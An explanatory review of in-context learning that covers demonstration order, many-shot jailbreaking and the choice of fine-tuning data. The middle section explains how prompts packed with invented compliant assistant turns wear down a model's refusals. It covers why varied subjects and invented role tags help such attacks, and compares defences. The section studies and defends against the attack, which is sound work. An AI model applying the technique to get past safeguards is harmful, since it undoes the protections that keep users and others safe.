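Every row and column now has a standard deviation of 2, so $r$ is 1. But all three sets and all three orders average 72, so no set or order is better in general, and only the combination matters. Random changes in individual answers also push $r$ towards 1. If 100 of the 500 answers were independent coin flips for each prompt, they alone would produce a standard deviation of 1 point in both measures. The study shows that reordering the demonstrations can change accuracy about as much as replacing them, but it doesn't show that some orders are good regardless of the demonstrations.

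### Why the early swings were so much larger

The standard deviation of 2 points is much smaller than the swing from 54% to 93% partly because the two figures measure spread differently. Zhao and colleagues' figure is the gap between the best and worst of 24 orders, for one of the ten sets they tested. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, such a gap is typically about 3.9 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 2 points would then give a gap of about 8 points, and a gap of 39 points would need a standard deviation of about 10.

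Differences between the models probably explain much of the remaining gap between 2 and 10. Lu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 10.7 points on film reviews for GPT-3 2.7B but only 0.6 for GPT-3 175B. On another task, judging whether a sentence was subjective or objective, GPT-3 175B still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

The early prompts also had only about four demonstrations, often with two labels, so the last label could have a strong effect. Li and colleagues used more demonstrations and always balanced the labels. But the number of demonstrations is probably not the main reason, because accuracy still varied a lot between prompts when Zhao and colleagues used 16.

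Order matters much more for some combinations of model and task than the average suggests. When Llama-3.1-8B classified the encyclopedia entries, its order sensitivity was 8.8 points. Its accuracy averaged 32.6% over 128 orders and reached 64.3% with the best one. Most combinations showed much smaller effects. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also reports small effects for text classification and simple regression problems, where the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss.

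### Order in long prompts

Randomly reordering the demonstrations affects classification less when there are hundreds of them. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many of the model's answers as shuffling 10.

Grouping demonstrations by label can still hurt performance a lot. When Bertsch and colleagues did this with 1,169 demonstrations, the performance of a version of Llama 2 fell by 25.7 percentage points. They suggest that the model needs to compare demonstrations with different labels and can do so only when they are close together in the prompt. A spreadsheet sorted by category has this order, so it is worth shuffling the rows before pasting them into a prompt.

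Order may have a different effect when the demonstrations are worked solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same demonstrations in five random orders and report that results varied more between orders as they added more worked solutions. When they repeated the experiment, this held for only some models. On number theory problems, Qwen3-8B's standard deviation rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.4 with 128, while Qwen3-14B's went from 0.9 to 0.8. Five orders also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

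Chung and colleagues propose arranging worked solutions so that the subject changes gradually, as in a textbook. They compute an embedding $e_i$ for each demonstration and treat the sequence of embeddings as a path. The angle at each demonstration measures how sharply the path turns:

$$\theta_i = \arccos \frac{(e_i - e_{i-1}) \cdot (e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\|e_i - e_{i-1}\| \, \|e_{i+1} - e_i\|}$$

The method searches for an order of demonstrations in which neighbours are close together and the path through their embeddings makes only small turns. For example, if three embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the order 0, 1, 2 has no turn, while the order 0, 2, 1 has a turn of 180 degrees.

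With 16 geometry solutions, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the others in this section, from 76.0% to 81.2%. To check whether the turns themselves mattered, the researchers built another order that kept similar solutions close together but turned sharply. GPT-5.2 scored 72.7% with this order and 80.4% with a smooth one built from the same embeddings. So order can still matter for a fairly recent model. With 128 solutions, however, the smooth order raised accuracy by only 0.2 points over the original one. The gain should have grown if order mattered more in longer prompts. On questions about detective novels it did grow, from nothing with 16 demonstrations to 2.6 points with 128.

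### Finding a good order for a task

The most direct method is to try many orders on questions with known answers and keep the best order. Li and colleagues did this with up to 128 random orders. Using more than about 250 questions, up to 1,000, made little further difference. The table shows the accuracy on new questions.

| Model and task | Average order (%) | Chosen order (%) | Best order (%) |
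| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, encyclopedia entries | 32.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B, encyclopedia entries | 84.7 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 62.5 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 65.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that in classification the chosen order reached about 99% of the best order's accuracy, but an average order often reaches well over 90%. The search greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on the encyclopedia entries. Elsewhere it typically gained a point or two, and for Gemma-7B it did slightly worse than an average order.

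A good order for one dataset did not help with another. On competition mathematics, nine models averaged 14.5% with the best order for school mathematics, 14.8% with a random order and 18.8% with the best order for competition mathematics. This is expected because the researchers had sorted the problems alphabetically. An order was therefore a rule such as "put the fifth problem in the alphabet first", and there is no reason to expect that rule to help with a different set of problems.

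Lu and colleagues looked for good orders without using any labelled questions beyond the demonstrations. They had the model write new reviews and classify them using each order of the demonstrations, then preferred the orders that spread the labels most evenly. For film reviews, this raised GPT-2 1.5B's accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method counters a model's tendency to give every review the same label, so it may help less with models that don't do this. Batorski and Swoboda (2026) tested it in *PLR* on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight demonstrations and five classification tasks. The method averaged 72.6%, the same as leaving the demonstrations in their original order.

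Their own method learns from labelled questions which demonstrations should come early. Each demonstration $i$ has a score $\theta_i$. To generate an order, the program draws the demonstration for each position from those that remain, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ remaining}} e^{\theta_j}}$$

Batorski and Swoboda's method tests a batch of orders, keeps the best fifth, adjusts its scores to make similar orders more likely, and repeats. With the same eight demonstrations, it averaged 76.1%, compared with 74.8% for testing the same number of random orders and keeping the best. Most of the gain over the original order therefore came from trying many orders. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

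Another option is to remove the order altogether. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) describes Batch-ICL, which gives the model each demonstration in a separate prompt and combines the resulting changes in the label probabilities. Researchers have tested it only on classification.

### Choosing an order for each question

The best order can also differ from one question to the next. Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025), in *OptiSeq*, propose a method that needs no labelled questions beyond the demonstrations. With three demonstrations, it works as follows:

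1. Run the model on the question with all six orders, which gives up to six different answers.
2. Remove the demonstrations, leaving only the instruction and the question.
3. Compute the log-probability the model gives to each answer in this shorter prompt.
4. Keep the answer with the highest log-probability, and with it the order that produced it.

Step 3 leaves out the demonstrations because the model tends to be confident in whatever answer a given order leads to, right or wrong. Without them, the model evaluates all the answers in the same context.

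The researchers tested five models with 8 to 70 billion weights, none of them recent. The method beat a random order by an average of about 10.5 percentage points when models had to choose which software services to call, and in what sequence, to fulfil a request. In text classification, the average gain was about 6 points. In one of the software-service tests, Llama-3-8B improved from 40.8% to 61.2%.

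Some of this gain may have little to do with order. The method generates six answers and picks one, which could help even if all six came from repeated runs with a single order. Bhope and colleagues compare it with other ways of choosing an order, which doesn't rule this out. Step 3 also relies on the model's predictions without demonstrations, so it should work badly when labels such as "class_00" get their meaning only from the prompt.

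The other problem is computation, since five demonstrations would require 120 orders for every question. A faster version always puts the demonstration most similar to the question first, which cuts the orders for three demonstrations from six to two, but it scored 52.3% in the software test, compared with 61.2% for the full method.

### Order in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to be less sensitive to the order of examples than prompting is. Lu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gao and colleagues that reached this conclusion. LLaMA-7B's probabilities also changed less when researchers reordered its training examples than when they reordered the same examples in its prompt.

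A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a model trains on example $a$ and then on example $b$, with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of their losses at the starting weights, and $H_a$ and $H_b$ the Hessians. Compared with training on $b$ first, the final weights differ by about

$$\eta^2 (H_b \, g_a - H_a \, g_b)$$

Each step changes the weights in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, but swapping two steps changes the result only in proportion to $\eta^2$, which is much smaller when $\eta$ is small. In the earlier model with a single weight $w$, the loss on a number is half its squared distance from $w$. If $w$ starts at 3 and the model trains on the numbers 1 and 6 with a learning rate of 0.01, $w$ ends at 3.0102 when 6 comes last and 3.0097 when 1 comes last. With a learning rate of 0.5, the results are 4 and 2.75, so the last example clearly has more influence.

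Developers generally fine-tune with small learning rates, but they take many steps, and small differences can add up. The calculation covers only two neighbouring steps, so it does not rule out a large effect when a developer trains a model on all the examples of one kind before starting on another.

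## What do harmful demonstrations in a prompt do, and which defences work?

Demonstrations in a prompt can undo some of a chat model's safety training. If they show an assistant answering requests that the model would normally refuse, the model may learn to answer such requests too. Researchers call a prompt that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Early versions of this attack used only a few demonstrations. At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in only about 4,000 tokens. As that limit grew, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to 256 harmful demonstrations. Each demonstration was an invented exchange in which an assistant complied with a harmful request, and the prompt ended with a new request.

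Five harmful demonstrations in a prompt never made Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, respond harmfully, but 256 did so consistently. On requests for harmful help, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the undesirable answers.

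Demonstrations on subjects unrelated to the final request were still effective if they covered a range of subjects, but had little effect if they all came from one. This may be because a narrow set also fits the rule "comply with requests of this kind", while a broad set mostly fits "comply with anything". A filter therefore can't rely on finding demonstrations that resemble the final request.

### The power law

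A model may become more likely to comply long before it actually does. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the loss on a harmful reply, $-\log P$, which falls as the reply becomes more probable. With $n$ demonstrations, the average loss followed a power law:

$$-\log P = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$K$ is a floor that the loss approaches in very long prompts. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log(\text{loss}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

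This is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The intercept, $\log C$, measures how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, and the slope, $\alpha$, measures how quickly demonstrations make it more likely.

The table shows the probability of a harmful reply in a made-up example. The original model has $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The other columns show the effect of doubling $C$ or halving $\alpha$.

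| Demonstrations | Original model | $C$ doubled | $\alpha$ halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Halving the slope does more than doubling $C$ in long prompts. It raises the number of demonstrations an attacker needs to reach a probability of 37% from 64 to 4,096. Doubling $C$ looks like the better defence in short prompts, but an attacker can cancel it by using four times as many demonstrations.

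Ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia and common-sense questions, followed the same kind of law. The attack therefore probably relies on the same ability that lets a model learn useful tasks from a prompt, so it is hard to block the attack without weakening that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations.

### What safety training changes

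Anil and colleagues tracked the law while they trained models to be helpful and harmless. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, both raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested it with up to 30. Again, the intercept rose but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave a similar result. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes this kind of training as merely delaying the jailbreak.

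The log-odds picture gives a possible explanation. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat a model as having a safe and a harmful way of behaving, with the prompt as evidence about which one applies. With $h$ harmful and $s$ safe demonstrations, the log-odds of harmful behaviour are roughly

$$L = L_0 + h a - s b$$

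where $L_0$ is the starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are the average evidence from one harmful and one safe demonstration. (A fuller version subtracts something for demonstrations that duplicate each other, which would explain why variety matters.)

On this reading, safety training mostly lowers $L_0$. Suppose that training reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a million, and that each harmful demonstration adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds then rises from about 35 to about 69, so a thousandfold reduction in the prior only doubles the length of the attack.

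A defence could instead reduce $a$ by stopping the model from treating harmful demonstrations as its own past behaviour. Presenting harmful answers as documents may have had this effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A test of the Bayesian reading

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, checked whether training changes the prior or the evidence. Their law can be written as a mixture of two behaviours:

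$$p_n = w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n) P^-, \qquad \log \frac{w_n}{1 - w_n} = \log \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \log \frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability of the next harmful reply after $n$ demonstrations. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of such a reply under the harmful behaviour and under the alternative, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the two behaviours. $K$ now measures how efficiently the model learns from each demonstration. If safety training changes only the priors, fitting this law before and after training should give different values of $\rho$ and similar values of the other parameters.

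Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour. With enough demonstrations, however, the fitted probability of that behaviour still rose to its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of the unsafe behaviour intact.

In small models trained on artificial text from five sources, a modest amount of fine-tuning on one source strongly changed the priors but not what the models knew about each source. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before they stopped picking up the other sources from a prompt. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more than the priors and even made text from the preferred source less probable. So "safety training lowers the prior"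 is a fair summary of some training methods but not all.

Other formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian law. Across seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only in the small artificial models. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. The split between prior and evidence is a useful description, but it depends on a formula that may be wrong.

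### Training that flattens the slope

Meta reported much better results from fine-tuning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training its models on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations. Refusals of harmless requests increased little or not at all. The published comparison covers only the largest model, with 405 billion weights, and uses internal tests that outsiders can't repeat.

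Independent tests found that Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the family, was still vulnerable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested two defences on it. Hidden tags mark each turn of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. In one defence, the company running the model strips these tags from anything a user submits, so that invented assistant turns look less like real ones. The researchers assumed that attackers would respond by inventing their own tags.

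The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were long attacks, with real or invented tags, that ended with the assistant behaving properly. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles. The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after 48 harmful demonstrations, or after 28 for the third set of requests.

| Test | No defence | Tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
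| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insulting the user | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. On three of the four tests, more demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, more demonstrations still made it more likely, but slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin there at about 256 demonstrations, which is four times as much text as their model could take in.

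Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the attacks with invented tags in their training data. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as those in their tests. Their model resisted two sets of requests it had not seen in training, but nobody knows whether it would resist much longer attacks.

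Stripping the tags may also work less well on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model was partly protected because it could not interpret the invented tags. When Anil and colleagues changed the tags in prompts for Claude 2.0, the attack did not get weaker.

Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary in-context learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at working out from examples that it should label digits as odd or even, though this was a fairly easy test because the training data also contained number puzzles. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a standard conversation test fell from 7.9 to 7.7 out of 10, which was not a significant difference. But in long everyday conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. Fine-tuning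 had changed the model's style, though its replies were still appropriate.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark text as the user's or the assistant's. This would have been the most direct way to stop the model from mistaking invented replies for its own. Weak vectors had no effect, and strong ones disrupted ordinary learning from the prompt as well.

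### Adding warnings and refusals to the prompt

Changing the prompt before it reaches the model can also work well. A written warning placed both before and after the user's text cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, according to figures given in Anthropic's summary. The test used requests involving deception, with 205 harmful demonstrations. Placing demonstrations of refusals before the user's text lowered the rate only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness.

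*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the position of the added text explains much of this difference. In this study, one fixed demonstration of a refusal was added after the final request. The table compares this defence with others on Llama-3.1-8B and shows the loss in ordinary performance, measured on a set of school mathematics problems.

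| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5 | 77.5 |
| Ten refusals added to the prompt | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| Fine-tuning (MTSA) | 28.0 | 74.8 |
| Fine-tuning (MUSE) | 25.0 | 75.8 |
| One refusal at the end | 4.2 | 77.8 |

The success rate was 58.0% when the same refusal came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it came in the middle. In log-odds, the refusal lowered the success rate by about 0.2 at the start and 3.7 at the end, so its effect was about sixteen times larger at the end. A simple sum of evidence can't explain this difference, because a sum ignores order. Recency bias is a more likely explanation, and it would also explain why Anil and colleagues had little success with refusals at the start.

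Chen and colleagues offer another account, in which harmful demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning and the refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction. As evidence, they show that the model's activations for a harmful request gradually move towards those for harmless requests as the number of demonstrations grows. The Bayesian account would also predict a gradual shift, so this evidence doesn't favour either account.

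Placing the added demonstration, with its refusal, after the attacker's request could also lower the success rate because the demonstration now contains the last request in the prompt, so the model might treat the attacker's request as already dealt with. If so, harmless questions should be affected too, but the mathematics score fell by only 0.3 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test.

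The defence also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it lowered the success rate from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. With up to 256 harmful demonstrations, the rate stayed at or below 4.2% in all four models tested. (The undefended rates are less certain. The paper gives 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 demonstrations in one place and with 256 in another.)

### Tests on models from 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Adding twelve text demonstrations raised the attack success rate from 10.8% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% for Gemini 3.5. The researchers had altered the demonstrations to make them more effective, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary harmful demonstrations and aren't comparable with those in the other studies.

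The figures allow a rough check of the log-odds formula. For GPT-5.4, the first four demonstrations added about 1.2 to the log-odds, and the next eight added only about 0.8. If each demonstration had counted equally, the next eight would have added about 2.4. The belief dynamics model, which discounts later demonstrations, describes this pattern better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that combines screening with safe demonstrations. A separate detector scores each prompt for risk. Low-risk prompts go through unchanged, the riskiest can be refused, and those in between get safe demonstrations just before the final request. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, this lowered the success rate of text attacks from 53.1% to 24.4%, while ordinary performance fell from 72.1 to 71.5. When every prompt got safe demonstrations instead, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time and ordinary performance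 fell further, to 70.3. Some of the selective defence's advantage may come from the refusals and not from the demonstrations.

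## Which training examples teach a model the most?

Instruction tuning can use millions of examples, but a small, well-chosen set sometimes works nearly as well. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

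People compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time. They tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

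In further tests on a model with 7 billion weights, ChatGPT graded the model's answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style, instead of unfiltered ones, raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange also led to better grades than wikiHow, where every question asks how to do something, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference to the grades.

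Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the 1,000 examples originally used to train the language model LIMA raised the share of excellent replies in its conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Those 30 examples probably had so much influence because none of the original examples had more than one turn.

### Style and skill

People comparing chat replies mostly notice style, so LIMA's results provide little evidence about harder skills. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B either on the LIMA examples or on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. They measured accuracy and used GPT-4o to choose between the two models' answers.

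| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples (%) | Accuracy, task examples (%) | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model (%) | GPT-4o prefers task model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.2 |
| Questions needing several facts | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. A preference score can therefore hide a large difference in skill.

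Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of task examples. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling until the data ran out. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, for example, doubling a model's accuracy would take $2^4 = 16$ times as many examples.

The two results are compatible if we distinguish reaching a good score from reaching the best possible one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much added information a pretrained model needs to reach a given score. For Olmo3-32B, 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, were enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics. With 151 kilobytes the model reached 78.4%, and even much larger additions brought no substantial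 improvement. Reaching the best possible score may take far more data than anyone tried.

A model can also learn the skill during later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a small amount of fine-tuning taught a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

### Small sets of reasoning examples

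In early 2025, two studies found that about a thousand examples could greatly improve a model's reasoning as well as its style. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training the same model on 100,000 examples from an older collection lowered the score to 6.5%, but those solutions were of a different kind. A fairer comparison is with 114,000 examples whose solutions came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training on those raised the score to 50.2%.

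Selecting the 817 examples took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, used several strong models to discard the easy ones, and chose among solutions written by people and models. With the same 500 problems, a model trained on clear solutions that included checks of their steps scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on bare solutions.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested selection better, because all the training sets they compared came from one pool of 59,000 questions with solutions by a Gemini model. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then chose a total of 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after training on different sets.

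| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread over subjects only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Choosing examples for diversity alone did not help on AIME. Training on the chosen thousand examples scored close to training on the full pool, with about a fiftieth of the computation. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap between the chosen and random sets is four problems. The sets rank in the same order on the other two tests, with smaller gaps.

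Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, according to the model that graded them. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. A wrong answer in training data, as in a demonstration, can evidently still show a model how to approach a task.

### Length and response ratio

Selecting data this way is expensive, so researchers have looked for simpler marks of a valuable example. In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four:

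- length, the number of tokens in the whole example;
- response ratio, the number of tokens in the response divided by the number in the prompt;
- prompt–response similarity, computed from embeddings;
- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words.

For each metric, they sorted the examples by score, split them into three groups with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They did this for two models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two collections of tasks (Natural Instructions and FLAN), which made 48 training runs. They measured each fine-tuned model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) on held-out examples, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade its answers to 100 questions.

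Response ratio was the most robust predictor. Its top group had lower perplexity than its other groups in all four combinations of model and collection. Prompt–response similarity also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle group did best. This may be because 48.7% of the examples with high response ratios were in the top similarity group on Natural Instructions, while on FLAN 49.2% were in the middle one.

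To test this, the researchers removed the third of FLAN with the highest response ratios, regrouped the rest by similarity and trained new models. The middle similarity group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity and regrouping the rest by response ratio hardly changed the results. So at least part of the apparent benefit of similarity came from response ratio, and not the other way round. The researchers ran no such test for semantic density, which also overlaps with response ratio.

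In FLAN, the median example in the top group had 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 response tokens, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other groups. Fine-tuning teaches a model mainly through the response, so with equal total tokens the top group gave the model far more to learn from, which explains the result. Response ratio is therefore a good guide for choosing examples when the total number of tokens is fixed, but the result doesn't show that each response token teaches more.

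Perplexity is an imperfect measure of usefulness. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity on held-out answers got worse as the model's own answers improved. Claude's grades overlapped too heavily between groups to show which examples were more useful. Necula and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, on a tenth of the training data.

### Similarity to the target task

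Unlike those four metrics, LESS, a method from 2024, is based on what the developer wants the model to learn, which it measures with a form of gradient similarity. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The developer supplies a few examples of the target task. LESS computes how each candidate training example would change the weights, compares that change with the gradients of the target examples by cosine similarity, and averages the similarity over several stages of training.

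Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, use only the gradient of the model's last layer, which is much cheaper to compute. For one example it is

$$g = \sum_t r_t \, h_t^\top$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations just before the model predicts token $t$, and $r_t$ is the list of prediction errors: the probability of every token in the vocabulary, minus 1 for the correct one. Multiplying out the dot product of two such gradients gives

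$$g \cdot g' = \sum_t \sum_s (r_t \cdot r'_s)(h_t \cdot h'_s)$$

Two examples get a high score when the model makes similar errors in similar contexts. Embeddings capture only whether the texts are alike, not what the model gets wrong.

Nayak and colleagues tested whether such scores predict training results. They ranked a large pool of examples by closeness to each of five target tasks, cut each ranking into ten groups, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target task only when the examples were ranked with LESS. But a lower loss did not always mean better answers, and on four of the five tasks the model performed better when trained on the closest group according to embeddings than on the closest group according to LESS. With another pool of examples, the simpler methods matched or beat LESS, and random selection often caught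 up as the number of examples rose towards 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of selection method makes only a modest difference. Across five tasks, four models and three budgets, the scores for their method and for random selection differed by an average of 2.6 points. Computing the gradients for LESS took at least 97% of the computation for selection and training, so training on more random examples might often be a better use of that computation.

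### Instruction-following difficulty

Another approach is to choose examples that the model finds hard. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) use a measure called instruction-following difficulty (IFD). For a prompt $x$ and response $y$,

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

where PPL is the perplexity of the response with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes the response much easier to predict, the ratio is low. A ratio near 1 means that the prompt hardly helps, either because the task is hard or because the response doesn't fit the prompt. *Task-Specificity Score* (2026) proposes a related measure of how far an instruction narrows down its response compared with other plausible instructions.

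Han and Huang then ask how much a candidate helps with other examples when it serves as a demonstration. For a candidate $a$ and another example $b$, which they call a probe, the in-context influence is the reduction in difficulty:

$$\text{ICI}_{a \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

Suppose the candidate is a one-sentence summary of an email, and the probe asks for a one-sentence summary of a news report. The probe's response has a perplexity of 20 on its own, 12 after its prompt, and 9 when the email example comes before that prompt. The difficulty falls from 12/20 = 0.6 to 9/20 = 0.45, so the influence is 0.15.

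The method uses five probes for each candidate, related to it but different from each other. It gives more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate:

$$\text{wICI}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \frac{1 - \cos(a, b)}{2} \, \text{ICI}_{a \to b}$$

If the news report has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the email example, its weight is 0.2 and it contributes 0.03. A second probe with a similarity of 0.2 and an influence of only 0.10 has a weight of 0.4 and contributes 0.04. With just these two probes, the weighted in-context influence would be the average of the two contributions, 0.035.

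Han and Huang's results show that harder examples are somewhat more influential in general, although they state in their abstract that difficulty correlates negatively with influence. The rank correlation between difficulty and unweighted influence was 0.39 on the Alpaca-GPT4 collection of examples and 0.26 on WizardLM. However, the hardest tenth and the most influential tenth shared only 10% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14% on WizardLM, and two random tenths would share 10%. The very hardest examples were therefore little or no more likely than others to be among the most influential.

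### From the prompt to training

Han and Huang tested whether good demonstrations also make good training examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the top 10% of each collection, as ranked by each method. GPT-4.1-mini then compared these models' answers with those of a model trained on the whole collection. A score of 1 means equally many wins and losses, and 1.2 means that wins exceeded losses by 20% of the questions.

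| How the tenth was chosen | Alpaca, Llama | Alpaca, Mistral | WizardLM, Llama | WizardLM, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality and complexity judged by models (DEITA) | 1.076 | 1.099 | 1.114 | 1.140 |
| Difficulty | 1.198 | 1.248 | 1.186 | 1.294 |
| Weighted influence, near-duplicates allowed | 1.155 | 1.198 | 1.154 | 1.239 |
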